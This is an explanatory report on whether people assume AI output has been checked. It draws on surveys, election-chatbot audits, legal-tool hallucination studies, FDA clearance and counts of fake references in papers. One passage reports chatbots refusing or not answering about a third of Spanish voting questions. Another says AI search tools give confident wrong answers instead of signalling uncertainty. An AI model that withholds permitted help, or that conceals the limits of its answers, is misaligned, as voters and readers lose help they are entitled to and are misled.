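Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, interviewed 21 American adults who used ChatGPT or similar general-purpose chatbots for mental health support at least once a month. Seven of them wrongly believed that HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, covered these conversations. HIPAA binds only certain healthcare providers and their business associates, and most chatbot companies are neither. These seven people assumed they had a safeguard, but against misuse of their data rather than against wrong answers.

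One man reasoned that a chatbot with a database of research should also have "all the same procedures and laws, like HIPAA". A woman said her therapists had always given her confidentiality documents to sign. She had never signed one for ChatGPT, but assumed the same promise was in "what I click to agree and submit". Another man expected Google's Gemini to follow the same laws as a counselor because the information was equally sensitive.

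The comparison with a therapist is understandable, since similar services often come under similar rules. But the woman was relying on a document she hadn't read, and 13 of the 21 people in the group said they never read privacy policies. Kwesi and colleagues cite earlier surveys by Joseph Turow in which 75 percent of people wrongly believed that a website with a privacy policy won't share their information with other companies. People seem to assume that a privacy policy protects them simply because it exists.

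It's less clear that the belief about HIPAA changed what people told the chatbot. As one would expect, the man who thought the chatbot was covered by the same laws took no precautions and called privacy concerns "irrelevant". The woman took none either, but she also said she needed help right away and couldn't afford a counselor. The man who expected Gemini to follow the same laws used an ad blocker and a VPN (a service that hides a user's network address) anyway. The interviewers didn't bring up privacy until partway through, so some participants may not have thought about the law before then.

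Kwesi and colleagues also report that people who held themselves responsible for protecting their data took more precautions than those who left it to companies or the government. This fits the theory that people do less when they share responsibility, but two of the quoted participants were exceptions. One held the company responsible and still removed identifying details from her messages. Another said that only the user would look after the user's interests, yet took no precautions because she assumed the company was selling her data anyway.

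The study included only 21 people, all from one online recruitment service, so it can't show how common the misconception is among all users. The interviews took place in August and September 2024, and people may know more now. The interviews are still among the best evidence that people assume a safeguard exists, because the participants stated the belief themselves and explained how they arrived at it.

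### Regulatory approval and validation elsewhere

People who discuss medical AI online seem more careful about what a law or regulator guarantees. Nayan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems*, analysed 6,514 posts from 14 medical communities on Reddit. They report that posters saw approval by the US Food and Drug Administration as a sign that a tool was trustworthy, but not as a guarantee that it was safe. Posters also distinguished between following HIPAA and being secure, and pointed to data breaches in healthcare.

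This is weak evidence about how people in general interpret FDA approval. The researchers selected posts that raised security, privacy or trust issues, so the sample would rarely include someone who stopped worrying after seeing that a tool had approval. Only 1.7 percent of the posts, or about 110, were mainly about the FDA, and the researchers don't say how many of those posts took each view.

Some posters relied on a human check. One wrote, "There is always still a physician approving or supervising the machine". Others doubted that clinicians could realistically review so much AI-generated material. A physician can approve every note but read few of them closely, so both could be right.

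In *Healthy skepticism in AI*, Marai, Baaden and colleagues (2026) describe clinicians who trusted tools because of checks done elsewhere. The five authors research data visualization, and most of their examples are prediction and image-analysis tools, not chatbots. Marai's team built tools that predict survival and side effects for patients with head and neck cancer. Clinicians around the world now consult these tools, as do patients and their families. The team's own clinicians say these users trust the tools because researchers had tested them on large datasets from several international centres.

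Testing is a better reason to trust a tool than most of the reasons people give for trusting AI, but it is a weaker one when the patient differs from those in the tests. Another research group saw physicians trust a tool that outlines the colon in medical scans. Its developers had tested it on a fairly large dataset from three imaging machines, but the physicians probably didn't know that the sample might lack variety. The size of the dataset doesn't show whether the tool will work at a hospital with a fourth type of machine.

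Marai's group also noticed clinicians "trusting unconditionally" the predictions of another medical tool, some of which the group knew were wrong. The tool could show the most similar earlier patients, giving users something to compare a prediction with. People who had helped build the tool loved this feature, but wider audiences didn't use it or see the point of it.

The researchers include themselves among the people who trust too easily. In 2024, Marai's group began using bin2cell, a model that finds the outlines of cells in images, and they admit that they "have not checked the credentials or validation". They think they trust it because it does what they need and works reasonably well. In 2025, several organisations wanted to use the group's own image-analysis tool months before the group had finished validating it.

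These two cases look like over-reliance without any belief that someone had already checked. Marai's group says that bin2cell was useful and that nobody in the group checked it, but doesn't say that it thought somebody had validated the tool. The accounts are anecdotes from researchers who are arguing for more skepticism and who don't report how many clinicians behaved this way. But these researchers knew which predictions were wrong, information that hardly any survey of trust can provide.

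### Why some people don't check

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 American adults in May 2025. The sample matched the census on age, gender, race, region and income. In one open question, they asked people whether they check the results they get from AI, and if so, why and how. Of the 890 people who gave usable answers, 75 percent said they checked at least sometimes, including 13 percent who said they always did. Another 24 percent said they checked rarely or never.

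People who didn't check gave several reasons. Some used AI only for entertainment or other things that didn't matter to them. Some said checking would defeat the purpose of a tool they used to save time, and one admitted to laziness. Others trusted the AI. One wrote that "it has access to the entire internet", and another believed AI tools because their responses came from data already on the web.

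None of the reasons Kelley and colleagues report is a belief that a person or company had checked the answer. The closest is the remark about data on the web. Someone who thinks the chatbot passes on existing pages may assume that other people have read and corrected them, which would be an assumption of collective validation. But the respondent didn't say so, and may have meant only that the AI has a lot of information.

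Since people could write whatever they liked, this is some evidence against the idea that assumed checks are a main reason for trusting chatbot answers. It isn't conclusive, because people may not mention an assumption they have never put into words, and the question was only about answers they had requested themselves. An analyst who has just typed a question into a chatbot has little reason to think that a colleague has reviewed the answer, but a manager who receives that answer in a memo does have reason to think so.

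A few respondents checked at first and then stopped because the answers seemed good. This can be sensible, but only with a longer record of checked answers than most people probably have. By the rule Lijo uses, 30 properly checked answers without an error show only that the error rate is probably below about 10 percent. People who have stopped checking also won't notice if the AI does worse on a new subject.

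### The appeal of "rigorous testing"

Kelley and colleagues also showed people short texts that a company might publish about its AI, and asked them to highlight which words they liked or found helpful and which they didn't. People reacted well to phrases such as "rigorous testing" and "ensure adequate privacy and security", and to reminders to check. About four people marked "Verify the results" as helpful for each person who marked it as unhelpful, compared with 1.5 to one for the preceding statement that AI can make mistakes. The researchers advise companies to describe the processes that make a product safe and accurate, give clear instructions for checking, and avoid repeating vague warnings.

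The advice about describing safety processes could lead readers to assume that a safeguard exists. A reader can't tell from the phrase "rigorous testing" what the company tested, how often the model failed or whether anyone tested questions like theirs. In the text respondents saw, the phrase came straight after a mention of "human oversight", which a reader could easily take to mean that people look at the answers. A reader who lowers their estimate of the error rate because of such a phrase could end up like the misled reader in Lijo's model.

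We don't know whether this happens, because Kelley and colleagues measured what people liked, not what they believed afterwards or whether they checked. A person can like a phrase and still think it is advertising. The researchers also recommend telling users to check, which might cancel out the reassurance. Dropping the vague warnings would probably do little harm, because they had weak effects in experiments.

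Three of the study's five authors work at Google, which sells AI products and so has an interest in the finding that AI companies should talk less about mistakes and more about their testing and constant improvement. The other two work at the research institute of the Ad Council, an American nonprofit that produces public-service advertising. Google's interest doesn't make the survey wrong, and the paper openly reports that people found AI unreliable.

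Some respondents asked for more useful information. One wanted to know "What categories are more reliable? What % of errors are found?" A company that answered these questions when describing its safety process would help people decide when to check. A statement such as "in our tests, 3 percent of medication doses were wrong, and we did not test doses for children" reassures readers about some answers and warns them about others, whereas the phrase "rigorous testing" reassures them about all answers equally.

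### What co-workers look for

The Microsoft survey by Choudhuri and colleagues is about the situation in the memo example. The researchers invited 20,000 Microsoft employees in July and August 2026 and received 1,534 valid responses. For the optional question about good and bad practice, 991 people gave usable answers.

Of these, 187 people (18.9 percent) described senders skipping checks or edits that the recipient then had to do. One reported receiving "Broken links, unvetted assumptions, and more". Another 149 answers (15.0 percent) were about signs that someone had or hadn't reviewed the work. In about half of these, people complained of unreviewed output, and in the rest they treated stock phrases and formatting, such as long dashes, as evidence that nobody had reviewed the work.

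People wrote freely about good and bad practice, so 18.9 percent is the share who mentioned the problem, not the share who had experienced it. More would probably have agreed if the researchers had asked them directly. But only about one in ten of the invited employees responded, and those with a grievance may have been keener to write. Microsoft also develops and sells AI tools, and most respondents used AI several times a day, so they may recognise its style more quickly than people elsewhere.

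Still, the answers show that many recipients look for evidence of a review rather than simply assuming one, but the evidence they use is poor. Long dashes suggest that an AI wrote the text, not that nobody checked it. A careful analyst might check every figure in a memo and keep the chatbot's phrasing, while a careless one might check nothing and ask the chatbot to sound more human. A manager who judges by style will distrust the checked memo and accept the unchecked one.

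Fifty-nine respondents wanted AI-assisted work to still sound like the sender, and some of them thought that good use of AI leaves no trace at all. If senders follow these standards, they remove the only clue that many recipients have.

Only 14 people (1.4 percent) said they resented "please verify" notes. More people (48) wanted senders to say what they had checked and what remained open. A note that did this would probably satisfy both groups, because it would show that the sender had done some of the work.

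The 22 interviews before the survey help explain why people rely on colleagues' checks. Choudhuri and colleagues found that the clearest sign of a competent human co-worker was that people no longer needed to verify their work. One interviewee said of such colleagues that "you realize that they're extremely good at what they do. So you trust them". This habit is reasonable, but a colleague may have earned that trust when they wrote everything themselves. If they start pasting in AI answers, their record no longer shows how reliable their work is, and their co-workers may not find out until late.

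Trust can also fall quickly once somebody notices that work wasn't checked. After receiving obviously unchecked AI work, one respondent said, "I'll be on guard for any future work from that person". The survey provides little evidence about unchecked work that looks fine, because recipients who never learn that nobody checked it can't complain about errors they haven't noticed.

### Who reads AI-written code

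Software developers have more formal checks than most office workers. A developer usually saves changes to the project's history (a commit), then asks colleagues to approve them before they go into the shared code (a pull request). When AI writes the code, the developer may not read it because a reviewer will look later, and the reviewer may assume that the developer has already read it.

In a 2026 Sonar survey of more than 1,100 professional developers, 96 percent said they didn't fully trust AI-generated code, but only 48 percent said they always verify it before committing it. Distrust alone evidently doesn't make developers check every time. In Sonar's follow-up article, Okuneva reports that 61 percent agreed that AI often produces code that "looks correct but isn't reliable".

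The gap is smaller than it sounds, though. Even slight doubt counts as not fully trusting the code, and a developer who verifies nine commits out of ten falls outside the 48 percent who always check. ITPro left out the word "always" when it reported that fewer than half of developers review the code before committing it. Some of the rest may also have good reason to wait, if automated tests and a colleague's review come after the commit. Sonar has something to gain from the impression that developers need help, because it sells code-checking tools. Its summary also reports that users of its product have fewer outages caused by AI-written code.

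*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 developers who work with AI coding agents, which write and change code with little supervision. Only 56 percent said they inspect diffs, the line-by-line lists of what the agent has changed, while 63 percent said they compare the output with the requirements. Sixty-nine percent agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the amount of code that agents produce.

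These developers don't treat AI code as already checked. Only 7 percent said they review pull requests with a lot of AI-written code in roughly the same way as others, and 57 percent look harder at whether the changes are needlessly large or complex. Half require an additional human review for high-risk changes. This is some of the clearest evidence against the idea that people are generally less careful with AI output.

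The risk may lie with people who later see only that a change was approved. A product manager, a customer or another developer may assume that the reviewer read every line, as reviewers perhaps did when a pull request was 100 lines long. If the reviewer only compared a 2,000-line change with its requirements, the approval is genuine but covers much less. None of these surveys covered what people who rely on an approval think the reviewer did.

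*An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), a study of how developers discuss low-quality AI code, describes reviewers who discovered that the code's author had not read it. They felt like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". Some teams have responded by requiring authors to review their own code before asking a colleague to, or by refusing pull requests of 500 lines or more. Others have authors walk colleagues through the code, which is harder to fake than ticking a box to confirm a self-review because authors who haven't read the code will find it hard to explain.

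The reviewers' surprise suggests they assumed the author had already read the code until they looked at it themselves. But the study collected complaints, so it can't show how often authors skip reading the code or how often reviewers fail to notice.

### Suspicious people who still rely on others

Most people are wary of AI when researchers ask about it in general. In Kelley and colleagues' survey, 70 percent said AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2 percent said it never does. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) gave 960 Americans scenarios in which a fictional chatbot failed, and found that they were widely aware of failures visible in its output, such as hallucinations. An explicit promise of human oversight doesn't reassure people much. In the Reuters Institute survey, 12 percent were comfortable with news made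 entirely by AI, and 21 percent were comfortable with AI-made news with a human in the loop.

People therefore don't generally assume that AI output has been checked. But being wary of AI doesn't protect someone who doesn't know they're looking at AI output. The manager in the memo example could truthfully say in a survey, "Chatbots make mistakes, and I always check their answers," and still forward the growth figure because it seems to come from an analyst. In the same Reuters Institute survey, only about 15 percent of respondents said they often or always suspect that a news outlet has used AI without labelling it.

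People who are wary of AI output can still be mistaken about the company practices and legal protections behind it. Li and colleagues found that participants were often unaware of failures that come from how companies design and release AI, including how they collect data. The seven people who thought HIPAA covered them may also have been wary of the output. An attentive reader can catch a made-up fact, but nothing in a chatbot's reply looks wrong when the law doesn't apply, so using the tool gives people no reason to doubt the protection.

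Surveys probably also overstate how much people check. Kelley and colleagues counted all 669 people who said they checked, about 75 percent of those who answered, including some who just read the answer through. Verification requires comparing the answer with another source, and only 226 people mentioned doing that, about a third of those who said they checked and a quarter of those who answered. Reporting only that 75 percent check would hide this difference, although 226 is a minimum because others may have compared sources without mentioning it.

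The wording of the question matters for the same reason. *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (2026) surveyed 163 software professionals in Finland about how they "validate" AI-written code. It used "validate" because people in a pilot had understood that word more easily, as it suggests confirming that the code is valid. "Review", "check" and "verify" can all be interpreted more loosely, and a developer who skims a change for a minute could honestly say they had reviewed or checked it.

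People may also describe what they think they should do rather than what they do. Several of Kwesi and colleagues' interviewees said they advise others to be careful with chatbots, but skipped the privacy policies themselves. In a Reuters Institute survey, 33 percent of people who had seen AI answers in search results said they always or often click through to the sources, and 28 percent said they rarely or never do. The institute warns that actual behaviour may differ. People can also misreport their behaviour without meaning to, like the airline pilots who remembered seeing cues that had not been there.

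One respondent to Kelley and colleagues wrote that company policy required them to check all AI responses, and that they would use another tool to check "the responses that seem suspect". They may check everything and give the suspicious answers a second look, or they may check only the suspicious ones. In the second case, a colleague who knows the policy will wrongly believe that the other responses were checked too. Of those who answered, 11 percent said they check when a result looks suspicious, absurd or at odds with what they know. Kelley and colleagues point out that this fails when the only errors are hard to spot. The analyst would have checked a growth rate of 400 percent against the statistics office's tables, but a growth rate of 11 percent looked normal.

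## Audits of what the safeguards cover

The chatbot that gave the analyst a growth rate of 11 percent had probably been tested for months before its release. It would have refused to explain how to build a bomb, and a line under the chat box warned that it could make mistakes. None of these safeguards included checking the growth rate against Polish statistics.

### Pre-release tests and misuse filters

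AI companies test a model's general behaviour before they release it, and afterwards run filters that look for misuse. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes two such tests. In one, the company gave its models 300 harmful requests about elections, such as for misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as for campaign material. The models were supposed to refuse the harmful requests and help with the legitimate ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 99.8 percent of the time. In the other test, Anthropic asked more than 600 questions about the US midterm elections, and Sonnet 4.6 searched the web before answering 95 percent of them.

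A model could pass both tests and still get a registration deadline wrong. Anthropic concluded from the second result that users were "consistently routed to up-to-date information", but a model that searches can still find an old page or misread a current one.

Two months later, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested chatbots' answers to voter questions. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.6 and five other models 15 questions for each of ten states, with web search switched on, and compared the responses with full answers they had compiled from official sources. Only 64 percent of Sonnet 4.6's English answers were accurate and complete. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best with 89 percent, and Meta's Muse Spark did worst with 61 percent.

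Across all six models, 12 percent of the English answers were outdated or wrong, and another 16 percent were incomplete. The researchers called an answer incomplete when its main point was right but a voter who followed it could still miss a deadline or have a ballot rejected. The share of accurate and complete answers was 71 percent in English and 55 percent in Spanish.

These error rates are probably higher than a typical American voter would see, because the researchers chose states where the rules had recently changed or were in dispute. They also asked each question only once, and a model may answer differently the next time. But even a much lower error rate would be compatible with a score of 99.8 percent on Anthropic's first test, because the two tests measure different things.

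The models did much better at rejecting false claims. De la Fuente's team also asked leading questions that assumed something false or misleading, for example about noncitizens voting or insecure voting machines. In English, no more than 4 percent of any model's answers agreed with the claim. The audit doesn't show whether filters, training or good search results explain this result. Muse Spark's answers rarely agreed with such claims, but it twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. So someone who tests a chatbot with a conspiracy theory and gets a sensible reply has learned little about whether it will give the correct deadlines.

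### Grounding in a trusted source

Grounding means giving a model documents or a database to answer from, so that it depends less on its training data. Several companies sell grounded legal research tools, which search a library of cases and statutes and then have a model write an answer from the results. Magesh and Surani (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, quote one supplier that described the method as "eliminating" hallucinations and another, LexisNexis, that guaranteed "hallucination-free" legal citations.

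A preregistered study put more than 200 legal questions to three legal AI products that draw on a legal library and to GPT-4, which had no such library. An answer counted as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that didn't support it. The three products hallucinated between 17 and 33 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for GPT-4.

By this comparison, grounding removed between a quarter and 60 percent of the hallucinations, a large benefit. Some of that reduction may have come from answering less, because one product, Ask Practical Law AI, gave incomplete answers or none to more than 60 percent of the questions. The tools have changed since 2024 and probably make fewer errors now. But in Lijo's example, checking is worthwhile when more than 5.6 percent of drafts contain an error. Even the best of these tools would need to have cut its error rate by two thirds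 before a lawyer facing the same time trade-off could reasonably skip the check. A lawyer who files a brief with a bad citation can also lose far more than ten hours.

LexisNexis's guarantee was also narrower than it sounds, because it covered only citations. A real case can fail to support the sentence that cites it, so a lawyer who clicks the link and finds a case with the right name has confirmed only that the case exists.

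Grounding can also help only with questions the trusted source covers. OpenAI announced in an October 2026 update to *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that ChatGPT now included voting information from Democracy Works, a nonpartisan organisation that works with election officials to compile registration rules, deadlines and voting locations. Anthropic announced a similar partnership.

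Nine days after OpenAI's update, Schaul and Duncan (2026) published *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, a *Washington Post* test of six chatbots. They requested guides for addresses in every US county and analysed more than 3,000 of them. The partnerships had not prevented significant errors. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that didn't exist, and Claude listed two candidates for state offices in Wyoming as running for the Senate. Forty-eight percent of the guides didn't name the address's congressional district. Of those that did, 22 percent named the wrong one, or about 11 percent of all the guides.

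The database may not have caused this. OpenAI's description of it includes registration, deadlines and voting locations, but not candidates or congressional districts. When a trusted source has no answer, a chatbot may use whatever it finds on the web. For an address in Burke County, Georgia, ChatGPT took the wrong district from a website that labels much of its content as AI-generated. The site's owner, surprised that ChatGPT had cited it, called himself "just a guy with a laptop". A voter who has heard about the partnership with election experts would have to open the links to discover that the district came from another source.

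Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News* found that the tools generally failed to indicate when they couldn't answer a question accurately, and gave wrong or speculative answers instead.

*AI and Elections* (2026), States United's audit of ChatGPT and Google's AI search, found that ChatGPT mentioned an official state election site in 88 percent of its answers about the nearest polling place, compared with 34 percent of its answers to other questions. The researchers think this is because a chatbot can't match an address it doesn't know to a precinct map, so it has to send the voter to the official lookup tool. Developers could aim to have chatbots refer users to official sources even when the model can produce a plausible answer itself.

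### Why election audits disagree

States United's audit also found a large improvement, from factual errors in 8.2 percent of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9 percent of Google's in autumn 2025 to no errors in 402 responses in early 2026. By contrast, Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by the company Forum AI in which nearly 36 percent of four chatbots' answers about elections contained a factual error.

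Google's results improved partly because, during the second round, it began replacing its written summaries of election topics with lists of links, which contain no written answer that could give a wrong deadline. All 79 responses the researchers collected through one test account were such lists. This doesn't explain ChatGPT's improvement, which seems real, although the second round covered only three of the original six states.

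The audits also used different kinds of questions. States United asked routine questions and counted false statements, so a list that left out half the candidates for governor did not count as an error. De la Fuente's team wrote more than half of its questions around particular states' unusual or changing rules. A company could honestly quote the zero and a critic the 36 percent, but a voter in Arizona could not use either number to judge how far to trust an answer about a rule that changed last month.

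### Medical-device clearance

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. "General wellness" products, which only encourage healthy habits, fall outside this review. Kwesi and colleagues explain that many chatbots people use for emotional support are in this category. The companion chatbot Replika can offer to "calm anxiety" without a device review as long as its maker doesn't claim that it treats a disorder. So whether the FDA reviews a product depends much more on what its maker claims than on how people use it.

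Review is also less demanding than many people would guess. Most AI devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, often without a new study in patients. *Not All AI Health Tools with Regulatory Authorization Are Clinically Validated* (Chouffani El Fassi et al., 2024) examined 521 AI devices that the FDA had authorised and found no published clinical validation data for 226 of them, or 43 percent. Only 22 had been tested in a randomised controlled trial.

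A doctor who takes clearance as evidence that researchers have tried a device on patients and published the results would be wrong about two devices in five. The missing publications don't prove that nobody tested those devices, because a maker may have given the FDA data that it never published. Also, a simple measuring tool may not need a trial.

The FDA clears a medical AI tool for a stated use. Suppose a hospital uses a cleared tool to flag possible bleeding on brain scans and a general chatbot to write the letter that explains the result to the patient. The FDA's review covers only the flagging of scans. If the chatbot writes "no further scan needed" when the radiologist asked for one in six weeks, that error falls outside the clearance, although the patient may have read on the hospital's website that the hospital uses FDA-cleared AI.

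### The reach of health-privacy law

HIPAA protects health information only when certain organisations hold it, mainly healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors. Some users wrongly believe it covers their conversations with ChatGPT. A description of a panic attack that is protected in a therapist's notes usually isn't protected when someone types it into a general-purpose chatbot at home, however sensitive it is. HIPAA can apply to the same words typed into the same model if a hospital offers the chatbot to its patients and has the required contract with the supplier.

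The European Union's data-protection law and California's privacy law, which both cover more than healthcare, may help. But *Can I Trust This Chatbot?* (Yener, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that legislators didn't write these laws with conversational AI in mind, which limits how well they apply to it.

Yener's team also examined the health chatbots that people actually get. They searched Apple's and Google's app stores and looked only at the first 20 results for each search, because few users scroll further. Of the 120 results, they kept 11 apps that were available in both stores and had at least 5,000 downloads, then added a health chatbot that runs inside ChatGPT. For each of the 12, a researcher created an account, used the chatbot for at least 20 minutes and read the privacy policy.

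Half of the apps showed no privacy policy during sign-up, and only two let people switch off data sharing at that stage. Most of the policies didn't address how the company protects the data. The sample was small. The researchers could also see only what a user sees, so an app with a poor policy might still store its data securely, but users have little basis for assuming that it does.

Even a chatbot that complied fully with HIPAA could answer a patient's question with the wrong dose.

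### Disclaimers

A disclaimer can at best prompt readers to check the output themselves, and general warnings have had weak effects in experiments. Disclaimers have also become much rarer in medical answers, where one might most expect them. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) gave 500 health questions and 1,500 medical images to models released over several years and counted how many responses included a medical disclaimer. For the questions, the share fell from 26.3 percent with models from 2022 to under 1 percent with models from 2025, and for the images, it fell from 19.6 percent in 2023 to about 1 percent in 2025.

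The researchers counted only warnings inside the answers, not permanent notices under the chat box. The models became more accurate over this period, which may justify some of the decline. But the warnings weren't a reliable signal even in 2022, when roughly three in four answers had none. A reader who assumed that the system had classified an answer as safe because it had no warning would have been wrong then, and would now make the same mistake with nearly every answer.

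A warning can lose much of its value if it comes too late in an answer. The chatbots in Schaul and Duncan's test usually mentioned that the voter guide might be wrong or pointed to an official lookup tool, but often only after hundreds of words of confident and partly incorrect detail. ChatGPT and Claude also put a separate link to a trusted partner's website below many election answers. This is more useful than a bare warning because it makes checking faster as well as recommending it.

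### Terms that leave the checking to the user

The terms that users accept can make them responsible for checking answers, even if they assume the supplier has already done so. Under OpenAI's terms of use of December 2024, users "must evaluate Output for accuracy and appropriateness" before using or sharing it. In its 2025 consumer terms, Anthropic tells users not to rely on outputs "without independently confirming their accuracy" and warns that an answer can be wrong even if its detail makes it look accurate.

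Both companies repeated the message in 2026 when they described their election safeguards. Anthropic encouraged people to "always verify anything important to them" through official sources, and OpenAI said that ChatGPT's responses link to such sources "so people can check the details for themselves". Companies have an obvious legal reason to say this, but it is also good advice because a supplier can't check every answer its model writes.

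Only the account holder sees the terms. In the memo example, the analyst clicked "agree" and so took on the duty to check the growth rate before sharing it. The manager and the client never saw the terms, and even if they had, they might have assumed that the analyst had complied.

The table sets out what each safeguard covers.

| Safeguard | What it tests or requires | What it leaves open | What audits found |
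|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release tests and misuse filters | Refusing harmful requests, helping with legitimate ones | Whether an answer is true | Sonnet 4.6 scored 99.8% on election policy, but 64% of its answers to voters were accurate and complete |
| Grounding | Giving the model a trusted source to answer from | Whether the source covers the question and supports the answer | Legal tools hallucinated 17–33% of the time, GPT-4 43% |
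| Device clearance | Evidence for one stated medical use | Other uses, and most general chatbots | No published clinical validation for 43% of 521 devices |
| HIPAA | How healthcare organisations and their contractors handle patient data | Accuracy, and most consumer chatbots | 6 of 12 health apps showed no privacy policy at sign-up |
| Disclaimers | Nothing | Whether anyone acts on them | Present in under 1% of 2025 models' answers to health questions |
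| Terms of use | Checking by the user | Whether the user checks | No audit here measured this |

### The same model by another route

A safeguard can also be missing because of how someone reaches the model. Most people use a company's own app or website, but software developers connect their products to the model through a developer interface (an API), which may not include the instructions, filters and notices the company adds to its app. For example, Anthropic describes its election banner, which links to a voter-information service, as a feature of its own website, Claude.ai. A voter who asks the same model through another company's app may not see it.

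*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports on a test of seven AI services for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. The testers used the exact wording of common election questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In an October sample, 13.9 percent of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9 percent could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten.

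NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* covered the test in November. Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it got similar results on the web interface. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's election answers.

Anthropic's explanation is plausible for some safeguards. The company said its partnership with Democracy Works brings official voting information into conversations on Claude.ai, so a test through the developer interface could have missed data that would have corrected an answer. A banner, however, appears beside the answer and doesn't change a wrong date in the text. If the results on the web interface were comparable, missing safeguards can't explain most of Claude's errors. But Gardner's announcement gives one rate for each service and doesn't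 separate the two interfaces, so readers can't judge how close the results were.

De la Fuente's team acknowledged the same problem in its own audit, because it had reached five of the six models through developer interfaces. It questioned the sixth, Muse Spark, through Meta's consumer chatbot, and Muse Spark had the lowest share of accurate and complete answers. The researchers warn against comparing Muse Spark directly with the others, but its result at least shows that a model tested through a consumer product can still score poorly.

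The safeguards in Gardner's test also varied with the language of the question. Thirty-two percent of the Spanish questions about voting led to a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14 percent of the same questions in English. A refusal is safer than a wrong deadline, but it leaves the voter without help. An English speaker who tries the chatbot and recommends it to a Spanish-speaking neighbour wouldn't know that it answers fewer questions in Spanish.

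A firm that builds an internal assistant on a commercial model usually connects to it through a developer interface. Its employees may know the consumer app and expect the same links, warnings and trusted data, even if nobody at the firm has added them. The firm may also have added better safeguards, such as access to its own current leave policy. An audit of the consumer app can't show which safeguards the internal assistant has, so the firm has to test its own assistant on questions its employees ask.

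## Counts of AI errors that passed review

Most large counts of AI errors in finished work are counts of fake references to academic papers, which language models sometimes invent and authors sometimes leave in. Fake references are easier to count than errors such as wrong growth rates in memos, because a checker only has to find out whether a paper with the cited title exists. To count wrong growth rates, someone would have to check every number against its source.

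### Fake references in 2.5 million papers

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to August 2025. Most of the papers were preprints (papers posted before peer review) from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN. The rest were a 10 percent sample of recent peer-reviewed journal articles from the PubMed Central archive.

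A program extracted the title from each reference and searched for it in two large databases of academic work, allowing for small differences in spelling, and matched 95.1 percent of the references. Many of the rest weren't academic works or had titles the program had misread. The researchers used a language model to remove the non-academic sources and extracted the titles again, which left 1.54 percent unmatched. They looked these up in Google Scholar and accepted a reference if it had a clear match or if several papers cited the same title.

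Some references that still had no match were real works missing from the databases, so the researchers compared the unmatched rate with its level before language models came into wide use, rather than calling any single reference fake. The rate was fairly stable until late 2022 and rose sharply in 2023. For example, if 0.5 percent of references had no match before and 0.9 percent have none now, the estimated share of fakes is 0.4 percent.

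| Source | Papers checked | Estimated share of references that were fake, August 2025 | Estimated fake references that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 1,465,145 | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 261,928 | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 421,698 | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 374,807 | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The last figure is about ten times what the sample alone would give, so it seems to be an estimate for the whole archive. If so, nearly two thirds of that month's fake references were in peer-reviewed articles. The researchers estimate that papers from these four sources included 146,932 fake references in 2025, assuming the trend continued until December.

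Rates were highest in the social sciences and computer science. The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release, perhaps because AI tools had started to find references as well as polish text. Most affected papers contain only a few fake references. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by 0.1 points.

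Comparing with earlier years removes false positives from sources that stayed constant, but not from sources that grew. For example, authors may now cite more blog posts and software pages than they did in 2020, and the language model may not have removed them all. The researchers found more fake references in subfields where authors seem to use AI more for writing (a correlation of 0.44), and in individual papers whose abstracts look more AI-written. AI is therefore the most likely main cause, though the fields that use the most AI may also cite the most blog posts.

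The method also misses some fakes. It counts a real title with invented authors as a match, and it can do the same with an invented title that several papers have copied. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of works in Google Scholar that don't seem to exist but have an entry because other papers cite them. A careful reader who looks up such a reference may conclude that it is real, assuming that those who cited it had checked. The client's new employee made the same mistake with the 11 percent growth rate.

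### Moderators, reviewers and co-authors

Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected and found that the share of fake references in them had reached 2.2 percent by August 2025, more than four times the rate in accepted manuscripts. The moderators still let through an estimated 78.8 percent of all fake references. They aren't expected to check reference lists systematically, so many of the rejections were probably for other faults.

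The researchers checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to see how many fakes survived peer review. They report that 85.3 percent of the fake references were still there. This figure may make peer review look worse than it is, because the sample excludes papers that journals rejected over a fake reference. Any real works among the unmatched references would also raise the figure, since an editor has no reason to remove them. But authors often cut references when revising, so some of the other 14.7 percent may have disappeared without anyone noticing they were fake.

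Journals in the top tenth by scientific impact had fewer fake references, and those in the bottom tenth had more. Between these extremes, the rate varied from 0.11 to 0.24 percent with no clear relation to impact.

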